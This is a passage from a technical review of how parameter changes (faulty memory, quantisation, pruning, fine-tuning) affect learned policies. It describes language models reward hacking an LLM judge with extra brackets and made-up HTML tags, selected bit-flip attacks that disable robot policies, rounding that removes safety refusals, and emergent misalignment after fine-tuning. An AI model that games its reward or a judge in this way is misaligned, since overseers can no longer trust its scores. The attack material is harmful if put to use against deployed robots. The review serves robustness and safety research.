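Under this bound, a large P guarantees that the proxy is inaccurate, but the proxy can be inaccurate even when P is zero, because it could give uniformly high scores to a whole region of bad responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour such flat but wrong regions and even cause reward hacking there, although they didn't observe this. Their theory also assumes Gaussian policies with continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Distance between its responses is hard to define, and in mathematics a one-character change can make a correct answer wrong.

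The method did well in their experiments. For instructions, the table gives the share of responses that a judge preferred to a reference response, and for school mathematics problems it gives the accuracy. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Task and source of the reward | Size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, learned reward model | 0.5 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
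| | 1.5 | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3 | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5 | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5 | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5 | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The clearest case of reward hacking came from the mathematics runs with a language model as judge. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score while the true accuracy fell. The gradient norm increased as the hacking began. The larger model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after it.

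In a separate mathematics experiment, computing the extra gradient raised the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

These results are good evidence that the penalty helps, but they don't establish that it helps by finding flatter maxima. The gradient is zero at any exact maximum, sharp or flat, so the penalty can only affect the path that training takes. In a separate run on summarising text, Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest fall in reward among 32 random weight changes. They periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current model. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and sharpness and the proxy's error fell as it shrank. All three could have fallen simply because training was settling down, so the run doesn't show whether any of these falls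 caused another.

### Flattening images, weights or both

Image generators allow a more direct comparison between perturbing a model's parameters and perturbing its output. A *diffusion model* makes an image by gradually removing noise, and developers can train it further to produce images that a reward model scores more highly. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim trained such generators while perturbing the finished image, the generator's weights, or both, in the direction that most lowers the score.

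The weight change never touches the reward model. It alters the image, but only in ways that the generator can produce.

Kim and Sim trained with one reward model, HPSv2, and also scored the images with others. The table shows scores from ImageReward, which they did not use in training, for four existing training methods on the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Higher scores are better.

| Training method | No perturbation | Image only | Weights only | Both |
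|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Perturbing both the weights and the images always gave the best results, and neither perturbation alone was consistently better than the other. With DRTune, perturbing only the weights lowered the scores on HPSv2 and on PickScore, a third reward model, and perturbing only the images also lowered the PickScore. These results contradict Kim and Sim's description of each perturbation as helping on every measure.

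The evidence about people's own preferences is limited. In a study on larger generators, 17 participants preferred the results of perturbed training in 57% to 68% of comparisons. Kim and Sim call the study too small for definite conclusions.

They also tracked sharpness during one training run, measured as the fall in the reward model's score after a small harmful change to the image. Sharpness correlated negatively with the scores from other reward models (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). However, two quantities that both drift over a run can correlate even if neither affects the other. The test also changed the image rather than the generator's weights, so it doesn't show that the weights were at a sharp maximum.

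### Does reward hacking sit on sharper maxima?

All three lines of work on reward hacking assume that unintended solutions are more fragile than intended ones. Qiu and colleagues state this most directly, suggesting that evolution strategies resist reward hacking because a hacked solution usually has few high-reward neighbours in weight space, so its average reward is low when the weights are perturbed.

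Qiu and colleagues' evidence comes from training a language model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. Models trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained using evolution strategies never did, although they had no KL penalty and earned similar rewards. Qiu and colleagues tested one model, with four runs per setting, and didn't measure how the reward changed around the hacked solutions.

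A difference in how the methods choose tokens could instead explain the result, even if hacked solutions aren't sharp. GRPO samples each token at random during training, so it can produce a meaningless symbol by chance and then reinforce it. The copies in evolution strategies always choose their most likely token. Qiu and colleagues also mention this kind of explanation.

Hacked solutions may not be sharp in general. The reward function and the training algorithm treat intended and unintended ways of scoring well the same way, so there is no obvious reason why the unintended ones should all be sharp. Some may be very broad. If a judge prefers long answers, a model can score well by padding everything it writes. Small weight changes will probably leave its answers long, in which case averaging over noise would favour the hack.

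Training with perturbed parameters can still favour a hack that small weight changes often break, if the hack's reward is high enough. Suppose the intended behaviour gets a reward of 1 under every weight change that the noise is likely to produce, while a hack gets 3 under half of those changes and 0 under the rest. The hack has the higher average reward, 1.5, and its average would fall below 1 only if it worked under less than a third of the changes.

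The outcome also depends on whether training finds the hack. If one of 30 copies finds it by chance and the other 29 all earn the same lower reward, the conversion to scores gives that copy a score of √29, or about 5.4, however large its reward is. With the step size that Qiu and colleagues use, its term moves the weights about 9% of the way towards that copy, which may not be enough for later copies to find the hack again. Failing to find a hack within a limited number of rounds is therefore weak evidence that its average reward is low.

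To measure this directly, researchers would train many hacked and many honest versions of one base model to the same proxy reward. They would then add weight noise of increasing size to each version and record how quickly the proxy reward falls. They would need to match the noise by how much it changes the model's behaviour, or differences in weight scale could determine the result. They should also search for the most harmful weight changes, since SAM and the gradient penalty respond to steep directions that random noise can miss. Ackermann and colleagues' 32-change test would be a reasonable start, but they applied it to successive stages of one run rather than to hacked and honest models with equal rewards.

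The comparison would have to cover several kinds of hack, such as meaningless symbols, padding and formatting tricks that fool a judge. If hacked versions lost reward faster for nearly all of these hacks, flatness would be a useful general defence. If only the meaningless symbols proved fragile, developers would need to know which kind of hack to expect before relying on flatness.

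## Policies whose parameters change in deployment

Some policies run with different parameters from those that training produced. Faulty memory corrupts weights, engineers round or delete them to fit a network onto a small computer, and developers retrain policies that are already in use. In these cases a parameter perturbation describes the actual change, so researchers don't have to prove that it is equivalent to some other kind of disturbance.

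### Drones with faulty memory

Lowering a chip's supply voltage saves energy, but below a certain voltage some memory cells return the wrong bit. *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) studied what this does to a policy that steers a simulated drone around obstacles. The policy has about 1.1 megabytes of weights, stored as 8-bit numbers. If 1% of the bits are wrong, that is about 88,000 bits, and roughly 8% of the weights contain at least one error. The errors also affect intermediate results, which the processor keeps in the same memory.

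These errors follow a fixed pattern on any one drone. At a given voltage, the same cells fail on every read, but their locations differ from chip to chip.

| Bits in error | Ordinary policy | Policy trained with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The percentages are successful flights. Both policies use Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of each available action and the drone takes the action with the highest estimate. Training with bit errors repeats four steps:

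1. Fly with the uncorrupted network and store what happened.
2. Draw a batch of stored experience and calculate the gradient of the usual Q-learning loss.
3. Round the weights to 8 bits, flip each bit with a small probability, and calculate the gradient again with the corrupted weights.
4. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the uncorrupted weights.

Sharpness-aware minimisation also updates the original weights with a gradient computed at altered weights, but it uses worst-case alterations instead of random flips. The gradient from step 2 keeps the policy working on hardware without faults.

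Each figure in the table averages 500 patterns of faulty cells, so an operator can't tell from it how failures are spread across drones. A success rate of 74.8% could mean that every drone fails on a quarter of its flights, or that a quarter of the drones fail on every flight.

The 1% row also overstates the practical benefit, because nobody would choose to fly at that error rate. At the best voltage, which gave an error rate of 0.025%, the drone used 15.6% less energy per flight than at the normal voltage and completed 18.5% more missions per battery charge, largely because a cooler processor needs a lighter heatsink. At an error rate of 0.5%, detours and failures had cut the number of missions to 10% below normal. At 0.025%, the specially trained policy succeeded on 88.4% of flights and, judging by the table, the ordinary one would have succeeded on about 80%.

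Because the faults are fixed, a drone can also learn to work around those in its own chip. At an even lower voltage, a second drone model succeeded on 63.8% of flights after training with random errors in the simulator, and on 84.8% after 6,000 more training steps on the faulty chip. The extra training used 2,711 joules, not counting the energy for flying. It saved about 10 joules a flight compared with the simulator-trained policy at its better voltage, so recovering the training energy would take around 260 flights.

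Knowing the locations of faults also helps image classifiers. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) stores each weight as the nearest value that its faulty cells can hold and adds a penalty during training. On a small image task, a network with 3-bit weights tolerated faults in up to 30% of its bits.

### Errors that come and go

*MulBERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to groups of drones that learn together through a server. At the best voltage, the group completed 13.2% more missions than at normal voltage.

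In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) study errors in arithmetic rather than in memory. These errors leave the weights intact and change from one calculation to the next. They assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory, although the earlier drone study warned that such codes can fail when several bits in the same word are wrong.

The main test by Xie and colleagues uses an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model plans the subtasks, and a smaller network chooses the individual actions. The planner's success rate fell sharply when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong. The smaller network's success rate did not fall sharply until about 1 in 10,000 were wrong, an error rate 5,000 times as high. The paper gives two reasons for the difference. A passing error in the planner can misdirect the agent for many steps because the agent keeps following the bad plan, while the smaller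 network runs again at the next step and can correct its mistake. The language model also has a few very large internal values, which make its calculations easier to disrupt.

Xie and colleagues think retraining with faults would take too much computation for agents of this size. They instead add a circuit that replaces impossibly large results with zero, and rotate the planner's weights so that the large values spread out. The rotation doesn't change the planner's output on a fault-free chip. As with linear controllers, two sets of stored numbers can describe the same policy but differ in how well they tolerate errors.

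Training a language model with faults from the start can make it tolerate faults in use, at least up to about a billion weights. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of models on simulated hardware that dropped a new random set of four-weight blocks at every pass. These models lost almost none of their ability to predict text until the fault rate in use exceeded the rate in training, though they needed more training data. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly, and at high enough fault rates, those trained on more data did worse than those trained on less.

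The dropped blocks are more like random errors in a linear controller's gain at each step than like a faulty memory cell. Tolerating new faults at every pass doesn't show that a model would tolerate the same fault thousands of times in a row. McCourt and colleagues also measured text prediction, where a mistake doesn't alter the next test question, rather than control of a plant.

### Three selected bits or 300 random ones

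*Vision-language-action* (VLA) models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how many flipped bits it takes to disable one. They stored the weights as 8-bit integers and compared random flips with flips chosen to do the most harm.

On one set of simulated tasks, the 7-billion-weight model OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of trials. It succeeded in 80% with 300 random flips and averaged 90% over five sets of random flips, so random flips had no clear effect. Three selected flips reduced it to 0 successes in 50 trials. On three other sets of tasks, one to five selected flips were enough.

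The three bit flips changed each action by 0.105 on average, compared with a typical action size of 0.169. A change of that size might not matter in a single step, but the bits stay flipped for all of the roughly 200 steps in a trial. The tasks with the longest trials needed only one flip.

The number of flips needed to make a policy fail depends heavily on how it produces its actions. OpenVLA picks each component of the action from a list of 256 values. A variant that calculates the action directly failed after a single flip. The policies π₀ and π₀.₅, which refine random noise into an action over several steps, failed after about 100 and 300 flips respectively.

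These counts are only upper bounds on the number of flips needed. A less effective search needed about 1,000 flips to disable π₀, so a better one might need fewer than 100. Gao and colleagues looked for evidence that the step-by-step refinement dampens errors, but they don't claim to have shown that it causes the difference.

Protecting a small, well-chosen part of the memory can help a great deal. The table shows OpenVLA's success rate when the attacker can't change the protected weights and has to select new flips from the rest. Without flips, the rate was 90%.

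| Protected weights | 3 flips | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| A random 3.0% | 10% | not reported | not reported |
| One early layer, 3.1% | 80% | 83% | 60% |

For the variant that calculates actions directly, protecting the final layers (2.3% of the weights) didn't help. Protecting the early layer as well (5.3% in total) raised the number of flips needed to cause a large action error from 3 to 100. That test compared actions on recorded images and didn't run the robot. On π₀, even protecting 14% of the part that generates actions failed, because flips elsewhere could still do harm. Error-checking all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory.

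The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. A π₀.₅ policy placed a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts with its original weights, in 16 of 20 with 100 random bit flips, and in none of 20 with 100 selected flips. The experimenters changed the weights in software, so the trial doesn't show that an attacker could produce these faults in a chip. The random flips were spread over all layers and bit positions, whereas nearly all the selected ones were in one layer and changed the weights by large amounts. Random flips confined to that layer might also have harmed performance.

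The random-flip results don't show that such a robot could run at low voltage either. OpenVLA's weights occupy about 56 billion bits, so 300 flips amount to an error rate of about 5 in a billion. The lowest rate in the drone table is nearly 20,000 times as high. The results also depend on storing the weights as integers, which limits how much one flip can change a weight. When Gao and colleagues stored the weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, ten or more random flips led to invalid numbers.

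### Rounding the weights

*Quantisation* stores weights, and sometimes intermediate results, with fewer bits. It changes nearly every weight, but the engineer knows the rounding rule in advance and can include it in training.

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, did this for five simulated robots. During training, the policy calculates its actions with rounded weights, but the update ignores the rounding because rounding has no useful gradient. On all five robots, policies with 2 or 3 bits per weight had an average return within one standard deviation of the full-precision policy's. A 2-bit weight can only be −1, −0.5, 0 or 0.5 times the size of the largest weight in its layer. Rounding to these values changes the weights far more than the perturbations in earlier sections did, but the policy was trained with the rounding.

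Precision mattered most in the sensor readings. The HalfCheetah policy needed 8 bits per reading, although 3 bits per weight were enough. Rounding the readings discards information about the state, and the rest of the network can't recover it.

The quantised policies also withstood random sensor noise at least as well as the full-precision ones. Kresse and Lampert suggest that training on rounded readings teaches a policy to behave similarly in neighbouring states. If so, the benefit comes from perturbing the observations rather than the parameters. But the quantised networks were also smaller on most of the robots, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of quantisation.

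Robot policies with billions of weights are expensive to retrain, so engineers usually round the weights after training. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested such policies in more than 180,000 simulated trials. The trials used a standard set of tasks and a harder set with changes to the camera angle, lighting, wording, sensor noise and other conditions. The rounding methods included general-purpose ones, such as AWQ, and ones designed for robots, such as QuantVLA and the method from *ActQuant* (2026), which gives more bits to the weights that affect actions most.

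| Policy and method | Bits per weight | Standard tasks | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, plain rounding | 4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π₀.₅, ActQuant | 4 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π₀.₅, ActQuant | 3 | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant | 4 | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | 4 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ | 4 | −0.7 | −4.3 |

The last two columns show the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unrounded policy on the same tasks. Most of the losses were much larger under changed conditions. The one-number plant behaves similarly, since a lower gain can leave it stable but less able to resist a constant push. An engineer who tests a changed policy only under ideal conditions can miss how the change affects its tolerance of other conditions.

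Rounding the weights may not explain all of these losses, because ActQuant and QuantVLA also rounded intermediate results. Plain 4-bit rounding caused no significant loss on three of the four policies. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026) rounded both weights and intermediate results to 4 bits, and its policies stayed within about two points of their 16-bit success rates on standard tasks.

The size of the action error did not reliably predict success. On π₀.₅, the general methods' average error on recorded images ranged from 0.2% to 3.6%, with no difference in success. ActQuant's error was 3.3%, slightly less than AWQ's 3.6%, but under changed conditions ActQuant's success rate fell by 2.3 points and AWQ's hardly fell. Tests on recorded images also missed a crash. On a single camera frame, AWQ produced an internal value too large for the 16-bit format, which stopped the server and cut the success rate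 on one set of tasks to 84.4%.

Rounding a policy's weights hurts performance partly because small action errors lead the robot into new states. *ActQuant* compares two versions of a policy, both rounded to 2.5 bits per weight, with the original at every state the rounded versions visited. Early in a trial, their action errors differed by 13%. The gap later widened, and one version completed 38 of 50 trials while the other completed 6.

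Rounding more of a network can improve its performance. When *VLAQuantBench* (2026) increased the number of rounded layers in π₀.₅'s action-generating part from 126 to 167, the action error fell from 0.514 to 0.390 and the success rate rose. This happened only with one crude method that also rounded intermediate results to 4 bits. Similarly, making half of a change to a linear gain can be worse than making the whole change.

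### Deleting weights

*Pruning* sets weights to zero so that the computer can skip them. If a layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, deleting half of them changes the layer's weight vector by at least 27% of its length, even if the deleted weights are the smallest in magnitude.

Language models often keep most of their accuracy when engineers delete some of their weights. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 lost 3% to 7% of its accuracy on standard tests, depending on how the engineers chose which weights to delete. When *Don't Run with Scissors* (Jabbour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to robot policies, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 85.2% to zero. The navigation policy NaVILA's success rate fell from 43% to zero, and one of the methods raised the share of its trials with a collision from 23% to 100%.

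Jabbour and colleagues point to a difference in the weight matrices. In the language model they examined, a few directions account for much of each matrix, and deleting small weights mostly leaves those directions intact. In OpenVLA, the important information is spread over more directions. The tests also differ, since a robot has to get hundreds of consecutive actions roughly right, while a language model's test questions are separate. To undo some of the damage, Jabbour and colleagues store a compact approximation of the deleted weights and add its output back in. This restored NaVILA to 44% and, on object-handling tasks, raised the average success rate of two policies from 3.6% to 40.4%.

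The effect of pruning other policies also depends on which parts are removed. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) reports that removing 63% of the language component of OpenVLA-OFT cut its success rate on long tasks from 93.2% to 0.8%. But in *PruneCheck*, Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues (2026) removed 23 of the 24 connections between two parts of another policy without reducing the success of any of eight trained versions. They chose which connection to keep by running the policy with different connections removed. On one set of tasks, choosing it instead by a standard importance score, calculated without running the policy, reduced success from 100% to zero.

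Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, offers a guarantee instead of a test. Suppose pruning changes the weight matrix of layer k by δWₖ. In a network without biases, the action in state s then changes by at most

‖δWₖ‖ × ‖s‖ × (the product of the other layers' norms),

where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Biases add further terms. The formula needs no simulation, but the product can make it very loose. With four layers of norm 3, a state of length 1 and a change of norm 0.5, the bound is 13.5, which says nothing about a motor whose commands run from −1 to 1.

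When several layers are pruned, Shamrai adds their bounds, but the proof uses the original norms of layers that pruning has already changed. Pruning can increase a norm. For example, changing the −1 to 0 in the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) raises its norm from 1.41 to 1.62. Using the larger of each layer's original and pruned norms repairs the proof.

Shamrai acknowledges that the guarantee covers a single action, not the trajectory. The small-gain theorem can extend it to the trajectory when there are no biases, because the bound is then proportional to the state.

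### Language models after safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users often run versions with rounded parameters on cheaper hardware. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes 2025 findings that rounding can remove the trained refusals while the model still predicts ordinary text well, that some weaknesses appear only after rounding to 4 bits, and that rounding can restore up to 83% of the information developers had trained a model to forget.

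Rounding can undo training. If safety training moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the stored format keeps one decimal place, both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. Across many weights, though, a few will cross a rounding boundary and move by a full 0.1. On average these jumps make up for the lost changes, so rounding adds noise to the effect of training more than it erases it. A behaviour that depends on small changes to relatively few weights is the most likely to be lost.

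Rounding doesn't always make a model less safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse as well as weaken it, and that 4-bit rounding sometimes preserves trustworthy behaviour better than coarser rounding does. To find out whether rounding affects safety differently from other weight changes, researchers need to compare it with matched perturbations, which disturb the model equally. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) makes this comparison.

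Further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes weights in a direction that the new data determine. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, which the original model never did. Another version, trained on the same code, did not develop this behavior when the requests in its training data explained that the code was for a security class. The effect of fine-tuning can therefore depend on the context of the training examples, which random weight noise does not represent.

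### Identical weights, different actions

A policy's behaviour can also change when its weights haven't. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2,050.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. The server added numbers in an order that depended on how many requests it was processing at once. After they fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

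Such differences can disrupt reinforcement learning because developers often use one program to generate a model's responses and another to update its weights. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the probability of a 1,000-token response is off by a factor of about 2.7. The update then treats responses from one policy as if they came from another. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the reward collapsed partway through training unless they corrected for the mismatch or removed it.

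The robot policy π₀.₅ succeeded 3.7 percentage points less often under changed conditions when Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit weights in ActQuant's software instead of their own. They tentatively attribute about half of the gap to ActQuant's software reusing the same random noise for every action, and the rest to differences in how the two programs prepare the images. Someone who compared a rounded policy in one program with the original in the other could mistake this gap for an effect of rounding.

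*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes a case in a commercial service. Anthropic's servers had occasionally dropped the most likely next token because some operations used 16-bit arithmetic and others 32-bit. When engineers corrected this in August 2025 and removed an earlier workaround, they exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the servers select the wrong set of likely tokens. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and Anthropic's routine evaluations didn't catch the drop in quality that users were reporting. Perturbing the model's weights would not have revealed the bug either, because it was in the code that chooses tokens after the network has run.

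### Distance in weight space and damage

The bit-flip results provide a test of whether larger weight changes do more harm. In the 8-bit format that Gao and colleagues used, rounding shifts a weight by at most half a step, while flipping one bit shifts it by 1 to 128 steps. The table gives estimates of the Euclidean length of three changes to OpenVLA's 7 billion weights, assuming that a step is the same size in every layer.

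| Change | Length in steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding every weight to 8 bits | about 24,000 | Behaviour preserved |
| 300 random flips | about 900 | No clear loss |
| 3 selected flips | at most 222 | No successes |

Only the shortest change causes damage. Step sizes vary within the network, but the steps for the three selected weights would have to be about 100 times larger than usual for the change in those weights to be as long as the rounding error.

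A worst-case limit on the length of the weight change therefore gives the wrong answer whether it is large or small. A limit large enough to include the rounding error also includes the three selected flips, so the policy fails the test even though rounding is harmless. A limit small enough to exclude those flips covers less than 1% of the distance that rounding moves the weights.

For memory attacks, a limit on the number of altered weights models the real fault more closely. It might allow any three weights to take any value that the memory can hold. Nobody can check every such combination in a model with billions of weights, and a search that finds no harmful combination may have missed one.

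Random trials are even less likely to find a harmful bit flip. Suppose that 10,000 of OpenVLA's 56 billion bits could each disable it. A test with 300 random flips would hit one of them about once in 19,000 tries. But if low voltage corrupted 0.01% of the bits, a chip would have one of these harmful flips on average. Random tests can therefore be informative about random faults, provided they use the error rate expected in the real hardware.

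Training with random bit flips may not protect a policy against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip, because the attacker would look for the combinations that training is least likely to have included. Wan and colleagues tested their drones only with random faults and with fault patterns measured on real chips.

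## Which deployment failures each model represents

A robustness model represents a failure if and only if some perturbation it allows produces the same closed loop as the failure in every state. Often a perturbation matches the failure only in some states or on some machines.

### Weak motors and misread scales

A motor at 80% strength changes the running example's action from −0.5x to −0.4x. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.4 has the same effect, and so does a sensor that reads 20% low. In all three cases the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t).

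*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) would put these faults in three categories. The weak motor changes the plant's dynamics, the faulty sensor changes the observations, and the rounded k changes the "policy implementation", a category that also includes pruning and different hardware. These categories help an engineer decide what to repair, but one test with k = 0.4 is enough to find out whether the loop stays stable under all three faults.

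The policy's readings don't distinguish the motor fault from the sensor fault. Without pushes, the reading y obeys y(t+1) = 1.2 y(t) + 0.8 u(t) in both cases. But with the faulty sensor, the true state is 25% larger than the reading, so it misses any nonzero target that the reading meets. For example, a policy that holds the reading at 10 holds the true state at 12.5.

The faults also differ once the motor reaches its limit. If a healthy motor can deliver a force of at most 10, a motor at 80% strength can deliver at most 8 and can no longer bring back a state above 40. With a healthy motor, that threshold is 50 whether k is 0.5 or 0.4. From a state of 45, the state grows to 46 in one step with the weak motor but falls to 44 with the healthy motor and k = 0.4. The parameter change therefore matches the sensor fault in every state, but it matches the motor fault only while the commanded force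 stays within the motor's range.

### Offsets and gusts

In the policy u = −kx + b with k = 0.5, a sensor that always reads 1 too high lowers every action by 0.5. Lowering b by 0.5 has exactly the same effect, but no change in k does. In a neural network, changing the first layer's biases can likewise reproduce a constant sensor offset. A parameter test therefore covers sensor offsets only if it perturbs the biases.

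In the running example, a sensor offset moves the state more than twice as far as random sensor noise does, so random noise is a poor substitute for an offset. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark and software library for robust reinforcement learning, offers both new noise at each step and an offset that lasts for the whole run.

A policy with memory might estimate the offset and subtract it, but it can't in the running example, because an offset of 1 makes the readings move exactly as a constant push of −0.2 would. The policy should bring the reading to 1 in the first case and to zero in the second, but it can't distinguish the two.

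A gust is by definition a state disturbance. An action error can have the same effect only if a motor pushes the same variable, which is rare on a robot. In one test, Chen and colleagues push the torso of the one-legged Hopper with a force of 60 newtons for about a tenth of a second, but Hopper's three motors act at its joints. A gain error can't reproduce a gust either, because it has no effect when the system is at rest.

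### An added payload

Suppose a drone carries a load at its centre of mass that makes it 25% heavier. The same thrust then accelerates it only 80% as much, while gravity accelerates it as before. If we ignore air resistance, a change to the policy's parameters can reproduce this exactly by lowering the total thrust by 20% without changing the differences in thrust between the motors, which turn the drone.

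A load on a cable is different because it swings, which adds state variables to the plant that no change to the policy's weights can add. A simulator with the right mass and cable covers both cases.

### A one-step delay

If the action responds to the previous state instead of the current one, the running example without pushes becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − k x(t−1).

The system is stable if both roots of z² − 1.2z + k have magnitude below 1. With k = 0.5 the roots have magnitude 0.707, so the state still decays. With k = 1.2 they have magnitude 1.095. The strong correction arrives after the state has already moved, so the state swings back and forth with an amplitude that doubles about every eight steps.

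Without the delay, k = 1.2 looks safer than k = 0.5. It tolerates errors of up to 1 in either direction, compared with 0.3, and its H-infinity norm is 1.56 instead of 3.73. An engineer who tested only parameter changes and pushes would therefore choose k = 1.2, which fails when the delay is present.

The delay narrows the stable range of k from 0.2–2.2 to 0.2–1. A gain must be at least 1 to tolerate errors of up to 0.8 in both directions, so no gain with that much parameter tolerance is stable with the delay.

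A parameter change can reproduce a delay if the policy stores past readings. For example, swapping the values of k₀ and k₁ in the policy u = −k₀ x(t) − k₁ x(t−1), with k₀ = 0.5 and k₁ = 0, gives exactly the delayed loop. This is a large change, with a Euclidean length of 0.71, and a limit on the percentage change in each parameter would exclude it because k₁ starts at zero. An observation perturbation includes the delay more naturally, as a sensor reading of x(t−1) in place of x(t), provided the state never moves further in one step than the model's limit on sensor errors.

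Delays greatly reduce performance in simulation. On Hopper, the strongest methods of Chen and colleagues lost about two-thirds of their score with a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest scores survived only about a quarter of the runs with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds.

### An unfamiliar scene

*RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, summarises earlier findings that changes in lighting, texture and camera position reduce success by different amounts, and that extra objects lead to confusion, failed grasps and collisions. A change in lighting is an observation perturbation because it does not change the true state. But the usual limit on the size of the observation error is a poor guide to how much success will drop.

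Chen and colleagues trained the robot policy π₀.₅ to insert a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it under changes to its camera images and to gravity. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A brightness change altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Under the largest change in gravity, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance.

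In principle, a weight change can imitate blur. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so if a network's first layer can combine all the pixels freely, building that averaging into its weights would make the network respond to a sharp image as it would to a blurred one. Random weight noise is very unlikely to produce that pattern, however, and no weight change can make an unexpected object physically block a robot's arm.

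### A corrupted weight

Here the parameter perturbation is the deployment failure itself. The bit-flip attacks on robot policies showed that the size of the perturbation is a poor predictor of the harm it causes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, study this failure in language models that act over many steps. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, removing 20% of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers reduced the success rate to nearly zero. To counter this, they multiply each channel by 1 + ξ during training, where ξ is Gaussian noise, which is equivalent to scaling one column of the next weight matrix. The resulting models kept more of their performance under noise, pruning and quantisation, so training on one kind of weight change also helped with others.

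Wang and colleagues use less noise where the policy is more sensitive. This keeps training stable but leaves a weakness against attackers, because it trains the policy least on the most harmful changes. Their definition of robustness requires that the return rarely fall far below the *average return under perturbation*, so a policy that every perturbation ruins equally would count as robust. Comparing the return with the unperturbed return would fix this.

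The table summarizes the eight cases. "Within limit" means the model can represent the failure as long as the required error is below its size limit.

| Failure | Parameter perturbation | Observation perturbation | Control disturbance | State disturbance | Dynamics uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at 80% strength | Exact until the motor reaches its limit | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Exact |
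| Sensor reads 20% low | Exact | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Exact for the motion |
| Constant sensor offset | Exact if biases can change | Exact | Within limit | Within limit | No |
| Gust | No | Rarely | Only if a motor pushes the same variable | Exact | No |
| Added payload | Only in simple cases | Rarely | Only in simple cases | Within limit | Exact |
| One-step delay | Only if the policy stores past readings | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Only if the state includes past actions |
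| Unfamiliar scene | Some image changes | Exact if the allowed set includes the new images | Within limit | Within limit | Only for objects in the way |
| Corrupted weight | Exact | Rarely | Within limit | Within limit | Exact for the motion |

### Does one kind of robustness predict another?

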